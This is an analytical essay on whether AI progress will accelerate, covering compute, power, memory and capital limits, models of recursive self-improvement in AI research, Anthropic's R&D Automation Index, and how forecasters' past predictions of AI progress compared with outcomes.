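Real expectations also change quickly. The Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that some investors lowered their valuation of Anthropic from about 2 trillion dollars to 1.5 trillion within a week. The research firm New Constructs valued the company at 150 billion. In November, the first trades of its shares valued it at about 2 trillion again. Anthropic's revenue can't have changed much in those few weeks, so most of the movement came from changes in expectations.

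Some of the money advanced to AI companies also returns to the investors as sales. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Alongside its share sale, Anthropic raised 26 billion dollars from a group that included these two companies and the chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. If a chip maker invests 10 billion dollars in a laboratory that spends it on the chip maker's products, the chip maker's sales rise by 10 billion before any user of AI has paid anything. Such sales look like earnings from AI, but they depend on the same expectations as other investment and could disappear along with it.

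If funding stopped, the chips that companies have already installed would remain. If chip purchases have been growing 2.5-fold a year for a while, the latest year's chips make up about 60 per cent of the total. If purchases then stayed at that level, the total would grow by 60 per cent the next year and 38 per cent the year after, instead of 150 per cent each year. AI systems would keep improving, but a forecast that extended the old trend would soon be far too high.

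### What a trend forecast takes for granted

Many forecasts of AI extend a trend in what the systems can do. A common measure is the time horizon from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the time a skilled person would need for software tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Anyone who extends this trend assumes, as Moore did for chips, that resources will keep growing. The main resource here is compute, which also grew exponentially over those years. If its growth slows and nothing else makes up the difference, the forecast will be too high.

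Whitfill and colleagues worked out what happens to the time horizon if compute slows down. In their model, it depends on the compute used for training multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Algorithmic efficiency improves according to the research equation, with the compute used for experiments as the research effort. As with the ministry that raises its grant every year, efficiency then settles at a growth rate of λ/β times the growth rate of effort. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, the time horizon grows at the rate

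γ(1 + λ/β)g

Here γ (gamma) is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute. If γ, λ and β stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so a doubling time of seven months becomes fourteen months.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant using two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size and training compute but share the same training algorithms. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope for both families and all the tests explained 91 per cent of the variation within them, or 95 per cent after adjusting for how efficiently the developers had used the compute. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. But the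 line flattened somewhat among the largest models.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as the press reported them in 2025. In these projections, compute keeps growing at about its old rate until 2028 and then slows. AI systems would then reach a 50 per cent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend implies. For an 80 per cent success rate, the delay is seven years.

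When compute growth slows, harder tasks are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. Suppose compute growth halves two years from now, and the rate of progress halves with it. A milestone that was three years away will then need one more year of progress at the old rate. That will take two years, so the milestone will arrive a year late. A milestone that was five years away will need three more years of progress, which will take six, so it will arrive three years late.

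Whitfill and colleagues varied two assumptions. When they included human researchers, whose number could keep growing while compute growth slowed, halving compute growth reduced the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. When they allowed the curve to keep flattening, the delays became much longer, with week-long tasks coming seven years late instead of two.

The test with the two families checks the direct effect of training compute in the model, but not the effect of experiments on algorithms. With the values that Whitfill and colleagues use, λ/β is about 0.95, so almost half of the predicted slowdown depends on the untested part. The historical record can't test that part either, because compute, laboratory staff and time horizons all grew exponentially, just as the cost of solar panels fell while output rose, whatever the cause. The model also assumes that compute,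 not labour, limits research, so it excludes the possibility that AI systems working as researchers could speed up progress without more chips.

Some independent evidence suggests that better algorithms depend on more compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that algorithmic efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If progress came mainly from methods that work best at large scale, it would slow once models stopped growing. But researchers may have found such methods because they expected larger models, and might look for different ones if compute became scarce.

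The model gives a rough idea of what Epoch AI's new figure could mean. If a laboratory's compute growth fell from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold a year, the time horizon would grow about 23 per cent more slowly, so a seven-month doubling time would lengthen to about nine months. But Epoch AI estimates that the leading laboratories probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so their compute can grow faster than the world total if they rent a larger share. If they used a quarter of it now and the total grew 2.5-fold a year, their compute could grow 3.3-fold a year for about five years before they were using all of it.

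### Which limit comes first?

Electricity has not yet stopped the largest projects. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months. Each watt therefore supports about 40 per cent more computing every year, which slows the growth in demand for power but is far from enough to stop it. AI computers worldwide already draw tens of gigawatts, about as much as the state of New York. Records at single sites are weak evidence about smaller projects, which may be waiting for a grid connection.

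Memory chips may limit AI's growth more than electricity does. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute* summarizes the views of one analyst, Patel, who expects American power companies to add 20 gigawatts a year without a crisis but foresees a severe shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. The investment bank Jefferies also sees a shortage, according to New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026). Only three companies supply most of the world's standard computer memory, and they can now charge much more for it, so part of the growth in AI spending goes to higher prices instead of more computing.

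Capital is the most disputed limit. If capital spending kept growing by 70 per cent a year from 730 billion dollars, it would pass 2 trillion in 2028 and 3.5 trillion in 2029. The cloud companies' current businesses could not pay for that. Investors already have doubts, and the Arizona Daily Star describes a worldwide fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026, along with rising borrowing costs. Those who expect scaling to continue argue that the leading companies can still raise what they need for the next few years. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined Anthropic's building plans in August and concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

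Anthropic's share sale supports that reply. The company received about 79 billion dollars, almost six times what it had spent on compute in the first nine months of the year. The shares rose on a day when American share indexes fell to a seven-month low (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). However, the fastest-growing company in the industry should find it easiest to raise money, and 79 billion dollars is only about 15 per cent of Anthropic's reported obligations. The sale is good evidence about the next year or two, but much weaker evidence about 2029.

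Local opposition has had a small effect so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count by *The Economist*, which found that opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion over three years. That averages about $28 billion a year, or 4 per cent of the capital spending analysts expect from the five cloud companies in 2026. The effect is smaller still if some developers built elsewhere instead. Cancellations matter more if they are rising, because opponents in one town can copy what worked in another.

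The laboratories may also slow growth themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI called off the launch of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did worse than its predecessor on safety tests. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down, arguing that even an extra year or two, if used for safety work, could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster. Anthropic released a new model less than two weeks later. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that after the share sale Amodei promised that the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems". It is not yet clear whether Anthropic will do so if that reduces its revenue.

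A delayed launch interrupts the loop between capability and revenue, but it does not stop companies from building data centres. If a laboratory stops training for two months while new chips keep arriving, its next training run can use more chips, and it may fall behind by less than two months. A longer pause could damage growth more, because investors who expected revenue from the next model might stop investing, and cloud companies might then cancel chip orders for later years.

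## Is AI's help with its own research strong enough to accelerate it?

AI laboratories can add research labour by running more copies of a system they already have, instead of hiring people. To get more design work done, Intel had to recruit engineers or give its existing engineers better tools. A laboratory whose AI systems can do an engineer's job needs only more chips, or better software that runs more copies on the chips it has. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the result as a research workforce that expands as AI systems improve and then improves them further.

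Copying also shortens the loop, because starting another copy of a program is much faster than training a research scientist, which takes years. Anthropic already relies on copies to some extent. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. That number doesn't measure how much research the agents added, since copies can repeat each other's work and people still direct them.

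This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, but METR notes that people use the term very differently. Some mean any feedback from AI to its own improvement, some mean only feedback strong enough to accelerate growth, and others mean research that no longer involves people. Some feedback clearly exists, but it is much harder to establish whether it could produce self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up with a fixed number of researchers and chips.

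### Software, chip design and chip production

In March 2025 Forethought, a research organisation, estimated how strong three feedback loops would be once AI did all the work of improving AI. In the software loop, AI systems find better training methods and better ways to use trained systems. In the chip-technology loop, they design better chips and chip-making equipment. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chips.

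Forethought measures the strength of each loop with r, the number of times the output doubles when cumulative input doubles. For software, this is the ratio λ/β from the research equation. If software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research labour, progress accelerates when r is above 1.

The evidence on software comes from fields where researchers have tracked efficiency for years. Estimates of r are about 1.4 for training image-recognition systems, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan within given limits), 0.8 for chess programs and 3.5 for general problem-solving programs. These figures only measure doing the same task with less computing. Forethought raises the estimate to account for new abilities and lowers it because computing power for experiments is scarce, arriving at a central figure of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. It gives a 50 per cent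 chance that the software loop alone would accelerate progress. Greater confidence seems hard to justify when the range is so wide on both sides of 1, and chess programs may be a poor guide to AI research.

For chip technology, Forethought starts with an r of about 5, close to the 5.2 that follows from Moore's law and an 18-fold increase in research effort. It assumes that human thought makes up 60 per cent of the inputs, which lowers r to 3. It then doubles r to 6, because better chips allow both more copies and more capable systems. Finally, it cuts r to 4 because the easiest discoveries are gone. Chips are also approaching physical limits, so the true figure may be lower. The later adjustments are guesses, but they would have to be badly wrong to bring r below 1. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration from this loop alone at about 65 per cent.

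There is no comparable record for chip production, because nobody has built chip factories entirely with robots. The argument is that twice as many robots could build twice as many robots, so r would be at least 1, and better robots would push it higher. Scarce raw materials could push it lower, though in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity. Forethought's figure for this loop is 80 per cent.

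The loops reinforce each other, so Forethought adds their r values. This raises the odds that they are strong enough to 75 per cent for software and chip technology together, and 90 per cent for all three. If the first two loops were independent, the chance that at least one was strong enough by itself would be about 83 per cent. Forethought's 75 per cent is lower because the same problem could weaken both loops. For example, extra intelligence might help little with research.

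Forethought calls this a rough research note. Its odds leave out regulation and any decision to slow down, and they cover whether progress would accelerate, not how fast it would go. The two loops that seem most likely to accelerate, those for chips and factories, are also the slowest. A new chip takes years to reach a data centre and a new factory takes years to build, whereas a laboratory can use new software almost at once.

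### A threshold of about 15 per cent

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the software loop is now, while people still do much of the research. The loop has three links: research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems add to research effort. Multiplying the strengths of the links gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

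return to research × effort gained per point × 6.5 > 1

A point is one unit on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many tests of AI systems.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. The return to research is the ratio of their growth rates, so it equals 1. The figure for efficiency comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The figure for effort reflects the growth of laboratory staff and of the world's stock of AI chips.

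The 6.5 comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute. Multiplying compute by about 2.7 is associated with a score 6.5 points higher, or about 4.5 points per doubling. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the score by the same amount.

With a return of 1, each point has to add about 1/6.5, or 15 per cent, to research effort. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises the score by 4.5 points, and those points have to roughly double research effort to produce the next doubling in efficiency. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make the company's research about 15 per cent more productive.

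Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the gain per point, which nobody has measured. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not established that AI made engineers more productive. In April 2026, Anthropic published a survey in which its staff reported a roughly fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). That gives the whole loop a strength of about 0.56, a little over half of what acceleration requires.

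The fourfold figure is probably too high. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had saved them time. Technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold, and even a twofold gain over 16 points is only 4 per cent a point. Research also depends on chips, so research effort rises by less than staff productivity. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, roughly the share that researchers' salaries make up in one estimate of the cost of training models, then making staff four times as productive raises effort only 1.6-fold, or 3 per cent a point.

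But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. Suppose the first 12 points made researchers 1.5 times as productive and the last four supplied the rest of the fourfold gain. Each of the last four would then have added about 28 per cent, well above the threshold, although the average would still be 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the gain per point is increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

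The threshold is uncertain too, because estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. The table shows the threshold for each of the other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, still assuming threefold growth in research effort.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Effort each point must add |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
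| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (main estimate) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages, highest estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

A gain of 9 per cent a point would be enough for acceleration under the highest estimate, but far too little under the estimate for small models. Research effort may also have begun to grow more than threefold a year as laboratories run more agents, which would raise the threshold. Two of the economists behind the calibration call it "very loose" in their note for METR and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration. The evidence that the loop is still too weak is therefore moderate at best.

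A loop below the threshold can still have a large effect, as it did in solar power. At a strength of 0.56, growth in algorithmic efficiency would speed up and eventually settle at about 2.3 times the rate that growing numbers of staff and chips could sustain alone.

### What changes when AI does all the research

Davidson and colleagues get a much more dramatic result from a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. If AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors is automated, the model reaches a singularity, the point where its formula gives an infinite value, within six years.

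This is consistent with the loop being too weak today, because the simulation starts from automation that has not happened yet. If better algorithms halve the computing needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. When AI supplies 20 per cent of research effort and people and experiments supply the rest, doubling the copies raises total effort by only about 15 per cent. When AI supplies all of it, doubling the copies doubles total effort. With a return to research of 1, that alone brings the loop to the threshold, and any gain in the copies' ability takes it past the threshold. The loop can therefore become strong enough because AI does a larger share of the work, even if ideas are no easier to find.

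The six years therefore cannot be counted from 2026, and the result does not show when software research will be fully automatic. Davidson and colleagues find that the result still holds despite bottlenecks as long as AI takes over tasks quickly enough, so the speed of automation is the main thing to measure.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, tries to measure how much AI helps with its own research. He objects that in the standard model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. That model implies that some number of first-year computing students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli avoids this by separating capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research a given quantity of computing yields on those tasks.

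In Tadepalli's model, research accelerates only if AI's efficiency and the share of research tasks it can do both improve fast enough. If AI becomes very efficient but cannot take over the remaining tasks, the people who do those tasks limit the pace of research. If it takes over more tasks without becoming more efficient, the laboratory has to divide the same chips among more tasks.

He estimates that efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year while laboratory staff grows about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. For capability, he uses METR's time horizons. He calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. This gives a return of 3.45, well above 1. The calculation is a large extrapolation, because it applies a pattern from 96 test tasks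 to research projects that may take months.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the ranges of published estimates, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since the result depends on how he chose the ranges. It seems safer to conclude that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because it had the lower return in 80 per cent of the draws. Acceleration occurred in 85 per cent of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest. Published estimates of that progress differ about tenfold. The model leaves out the computing needed for training and experiments, and including it would probably make acceleration rarer.

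### Experiments, coordination and scale

The most obvious limit is a shortage of computing for experiments. A researcher with a new training method usually has to test it by training a model, and in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing for experiments and similar work, and the rest for final training runs. If every researcher needs a fixed number of chips, a million extra AI researchers would have to wait for chips. But if thought can replace some experiments, they could plan more carefully and run fewer.

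In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of labour and computing at leading AI laboratories to estimate how well one can substitute for the other. One version of their analysis suggested that the two are good substitutes. Another, which accounted for the growing size of the models that researchers have to test on, suggested that adding more of either would be nearly useless without more of the other. The question is still open, and data on human researchers may not settle it for AI researchers.

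Better judgement about which experiments to run would let researchers learn more from the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people in 64 per cent of cases in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for its 2025 models. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the test measures the ability that matters most when experiments are scarce.

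Trammell gives two reasons why, even with plenty of chips, adding copies of an AI researcher may not speed up research proportionally. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so extra chips can shorten the run only so far. Researchers also have to divide up the work and learn from each other's results. Copies of an AI system should be much easier to coordinate than people, because they start with the same knowledge and can share code and records immediately. But they tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to train AI researchers to think differently from each other.

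In a METR test, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of work for each 1 per cent increase in speed. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but gained little more once spending reached a few thousand dollars. If research in general works like this, cheaper copies of the same systems will soon add little, and only more capable systems will sustain the feedback loop. But the agents' results come from a single run on one small problem, and newer systems may keep finding improvements for longer.

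Chips could also hold back progress if better algorithms mainly help large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by training compute. Even if AI researchers then discovered excellent methods, the laboratory would gain little from them until it bought more chips. But a laboratory short of chips might look for methods that suit small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

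Progress could accelerate in AI research without accelerating in most other work. A computer can check within minutes whether a program runs faster, but not whether a business plan is wise. According to the companies' own reports, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but usually fail at complex debugging. An acceleration limited to easily checked work could transform mathematics and programming while other fields changed slowly. It might spread if, say, an AI system discovered how to learn new skills from very few examples.

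Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that AI will become central to AI research. He expects many small sources of friction, rather than one decisive limit, to keep progress closer to a straight line than an exponential. Agents are good at improving a single score, he writes, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. In the later stages of training, more than 90 per cent of the difficulty lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at other things. Lambert also recalls that automated model design caused excitement during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but never changed his job.

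Lambert argues that people's ability to supervise AI agents limits how much the agents can speed up research. A researcher can gain a lot from directing three or four agents, and some can direct 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. AI systems could assign the tasks instead, but he expects them to run into the same problem. Managers would still have to decide which experiments get billions of dollars' worth of computing.

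Lambert argues persuasively that these losses exist, but he does not measure them, and whether research accelerates depends on their size. A loop that would have a strength of 3 without friction still produces acceleration after losing half of it, because 1.5 remains, but a loop that starts at 1.5 falls to 0.75, and growth slows down.

Looking at a single company can also make the feedback seem weaker than it is. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several research organisations and shows that shared improvements can make the industry accelerate even when no single organisation could do so alone. Laboratories learn from each other's published work and hire each other's staff, so the feedback strength of 0.56, which is based on reports from Anthropic's staff, may leave out part of the feedback.

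### What the laboratories report

The most detailed measure so far is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as AI "leading" the work, AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude reached that level in less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and in 26 per cent by August. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that in more than 90 per cent of the work, AI does at least large parts of the task under close human direction. Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work that Anthropic measured.

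According to Tadepalli, Anthropic calculated the index by dividing the work into 378 categories, weighting each by the staff time spent on it and rating how far AI had taken it over. Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings or see which tasks Claude leads. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

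The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure the speed of research. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be smaller, because people spend time supervising, or larger, because AI also speeds up tasks it does not lead. A sharp rise in the index may also overstate the change in ability. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised them all to AL4.

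Counts of lines of code have a similar weakness. Anthropic says its engineers each added about eight times as many lines to its software per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But AI systems can easily produce long programs, and a longer program is not necessarily better, so this increase doesn't show that Anthropic's research became eight times as fast.

Anthropic and OpenAI benefit from high figures because they sell AI systems to programmers, and Anthropic published its index the month before it opened its accounts to investors. High figures also support Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. These motives don't make the figures false, and Anthropic would have had little reason to stress that Claude is not yet autonomous if it only wanted to impress customers. Still, an outside audit of the 378 ratings would be more useful than another total.

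In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used to run AI systems for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Laboratories would hardly give up so much computing for something that did not help them, so the increase is good evidence that AI has become more useful in research. But the figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not give the starting share, which could have risen from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent. If a laboratory divides its research spending sensibly, the share spent on running AI researchers shows roughly how much additional copies would help. Doubling the number of copies would raise research effort by less than 1 per cent if that share were 1 per cent, and by about 41 per cent if it were 50 per cent.

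## Have forecasts of AI progress been too low?

Forecasts of AI progress since 2022 have more often been too low than too high, for different reasons. Some forecasters expected companies to invest less than they did, some misjudged the tests that measure progress, and others neglected how AI's success feeds back into its later growth. Only the neglect of feedback supports Kurzweil's second claim, that planners predict too little growth because they hold resources fixed. Even an investment forecast that was too low is weak evidence for this claim on its own, because much of the money for AI comes from outside its feedback loop.

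### Forecasts and outcomes

The Forecasting Research Institute has run two of the main forecasting projects. Its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in forecasting contests. Its current panel, described in *Introducing LEAP*, is a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* evaluates a third group, 421 people who answered an online survey about 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

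The last set of forecasts comes from "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates sharply during 2027. The AI Futures Project checked its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

| Forecaster and date | Question | Forecast (median for groups) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Computing cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 | $35 million | About $60 million already in 2023 |
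| Tournament experts, 2022 | The same | $60 million | The same |
| Online survey on 2025 | RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems, where 1 is the human baseline | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Online survey on 2025 | FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Online survey on 2025 | SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Online survey on 2025 | OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer desktop | 60% | 72.6% |
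| Online survey on 2025 | Cybench: tasks from professional hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| Online survey on 2025 | Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | OpenAI's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Expert panel, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard): difficult programming problems, 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
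| Expert panel, spring 2026 | METR's 80 per cent time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also greatly underestimated some of AI's abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as July 2025, when it did. Scores also beat expectations on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). On average, superforecasters gave the four outcomes a 9.7 per cent chance and experts gave them 24.6 per cent. These are not four independent errors, though, because the rapid improvement of language models could explain them all.

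The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air and experts expected 600,000, but the actual figure was about 10,000. So these forecasters did not generally underestimate new technology.

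Individual forecasters also failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that this was partly because many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly. Assuming no change works well for forecasting whether a nuclear war will happen next year, but not for forecasting how well a language model will do in an exam.

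### When the test is the problem

The panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro looks far too low. In late 2025 the median expert expected a best score of 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent only by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

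However, a reader's comment under that article points out that GPT-5.2 solved 5 problems out of 15. When the experts made their forecasts, each of the top four models had solved one, and together they had solved three different ones. Each problem is worth almost 7 percentage points, so luck matters a lot. A model that solves 14 per cent of such problems on average would solve at least 5 out of 15 about one time in twenty. The question also counts the best score by any model, which makes a lucky high score more likely. The experts' forecasts were probably too low, but GPT-5.2 did not make five years of progress in a few weeks.

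Misjudging a test can also make a forecast too high. Respondents to the online survey overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, which they expected to approach the maximum because laboratories were training their models for that kind of task. They underestimated scores on Cybench, partly because some expected companies to withhold high scores that would make their models look dangerous. Neither error concerns the resources going into AI.

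The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of METR's 80 per cent time horizon, which is stricter than its usual measure, based on a 50 per cent success rate. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

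The experts' median forecast matches the old trend. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months, as METR's 50 per cent horizon did from 2019 to 2025, it would have grown from 1.5 hours in April to about 3.4 by the end of December. One model brought most of that increase in under three weeks. The record can't fall, so the final figure for 2026 will be the same or higher.

The experts were much more cautious about later years. Their median date for an 80 per cent horizon of eight hours was 2030. Getting from 3.4 hours to eight takes about one and a quarter doublings, so each doubling would take two to three years instead of seven months. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from two questions, and the median forecaster may be a different person for each. Still, the typical expert seems to have expected a sharp slowdown soon after 2026. The medians alone don't show whether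 the experts expected it to come from harder problems or scarcer money.

### What forecasters expected companies to spend

Forecasts of spending test the fixed-resource claim more directly than forecasts of test scores. The tournament asked what the computing for the largest AI experiment would cost by 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the answers with figures from Epoch AI, which put the cost at 60 million dollars for 2023. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2024 was no higher than that, and the superforecasters' was about 40 per cent lower.

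The forecast growth rates were further apart. The superforecasters' answers imply that spending would grow by 6 to 11 per cent a year between 2024 and 2050, and the experts' imply 6 to 20 per cent. Epoch AI's extrapolation of past trends gave 34 to 91 per cent. At 11 per cent, spending takes nearly seven years to double. Since 2020, the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year, far faster than the price of computation has fallen, so spending on training has risen quickly too. An average over 26 years could hide an early surge followed by a plateau, but the participants' low forecasts for 2024 suggest that most did not expect a surge.

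*Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* gives the tournament's spending forecasts almost no weight because the forecasts for 2024 and 2030 already looked very wrong.

In explaining their forecasts, one team of participants wrote that training costs seemed "stuck" at around 10 million dollars, and another that they had "flattened out". This reasoning is very close to a fixed-resource forecast. Other participants expected spending to stay low because chips and algorithms would improve, suitable training text would run short, or technology companies were cutting costs. These arguments about what would limit spending could have been right.

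Some participants in the tournament considered the feedback loop from success to money. One team argued that AI was only beginning to make money, and that the value it created would attract more spending. Others doubted that bigger training runs would bring in much profit and suggested that researchers had been showing off. Most forecasters seem to have judged the loop too weak to matter. Discussion did not correct this, since the experts started with higher spending forecasts than the superforecasters and lowered them after the two groups exchanged arguments.

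Hadshar then put the tournament's figures into a model from Epoch AI that estimates when transformative AI will arrive. The median date was 2036 with Epoch AI's own inputs, 2052 with the experts' inputs, and 2065 with the superforecasters'. Spending growth caused more of the difference than any other input.

But low spending forecasts explain only part of the superforecasters' scepticism. With their inputs, Epoch AI's model gave a 53 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070. When the institute asked them directly how likely AI was to make the world economy grow by more than 15 per cent in a single year by 2070, their median answer was 3.75 per cent. Most of the gap between their views and the model must have other causes, such as doubts about the model or about how quickly AI can change the economy.

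A forecaster can also get spending right and predict too little progress. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with a 2020 model by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. In her model, spending on the largest training run doubles every 2.5 years from 2025, whereas the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling time of 8.4 years. In a retrospective that a reader quotes in the discussion of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, the writer Scott Alexander judges that Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computing. Her large error was in algorithms, which improved by about 200 per cent a year instead of the 30 per cent she assumed. Over five years, the gain is 243-fold at the actual rate and 3.7-fold at hers.

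Alexander explains that Cotra relied mainly on a study of one image-recognition task, where researchers had already found the easy improvements. Her model underestimated progress because that task was a poor guide to the newest AI systems, not because she expected investment to stay flat.

Forecasters also underestimated revenue. In the online survey, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 16 billion dollars, but actual revenue was 30.4 billion. About half of this error came from an old starting figure. The survey gave the companies' combined revenue as 4.7 billion dollars, using a number for OpenAI from August 2024, but by December the total was about 6.4 billion. If respondents treated 4.7 billion as current, they expected 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about 22 billion from the correct starting figure. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

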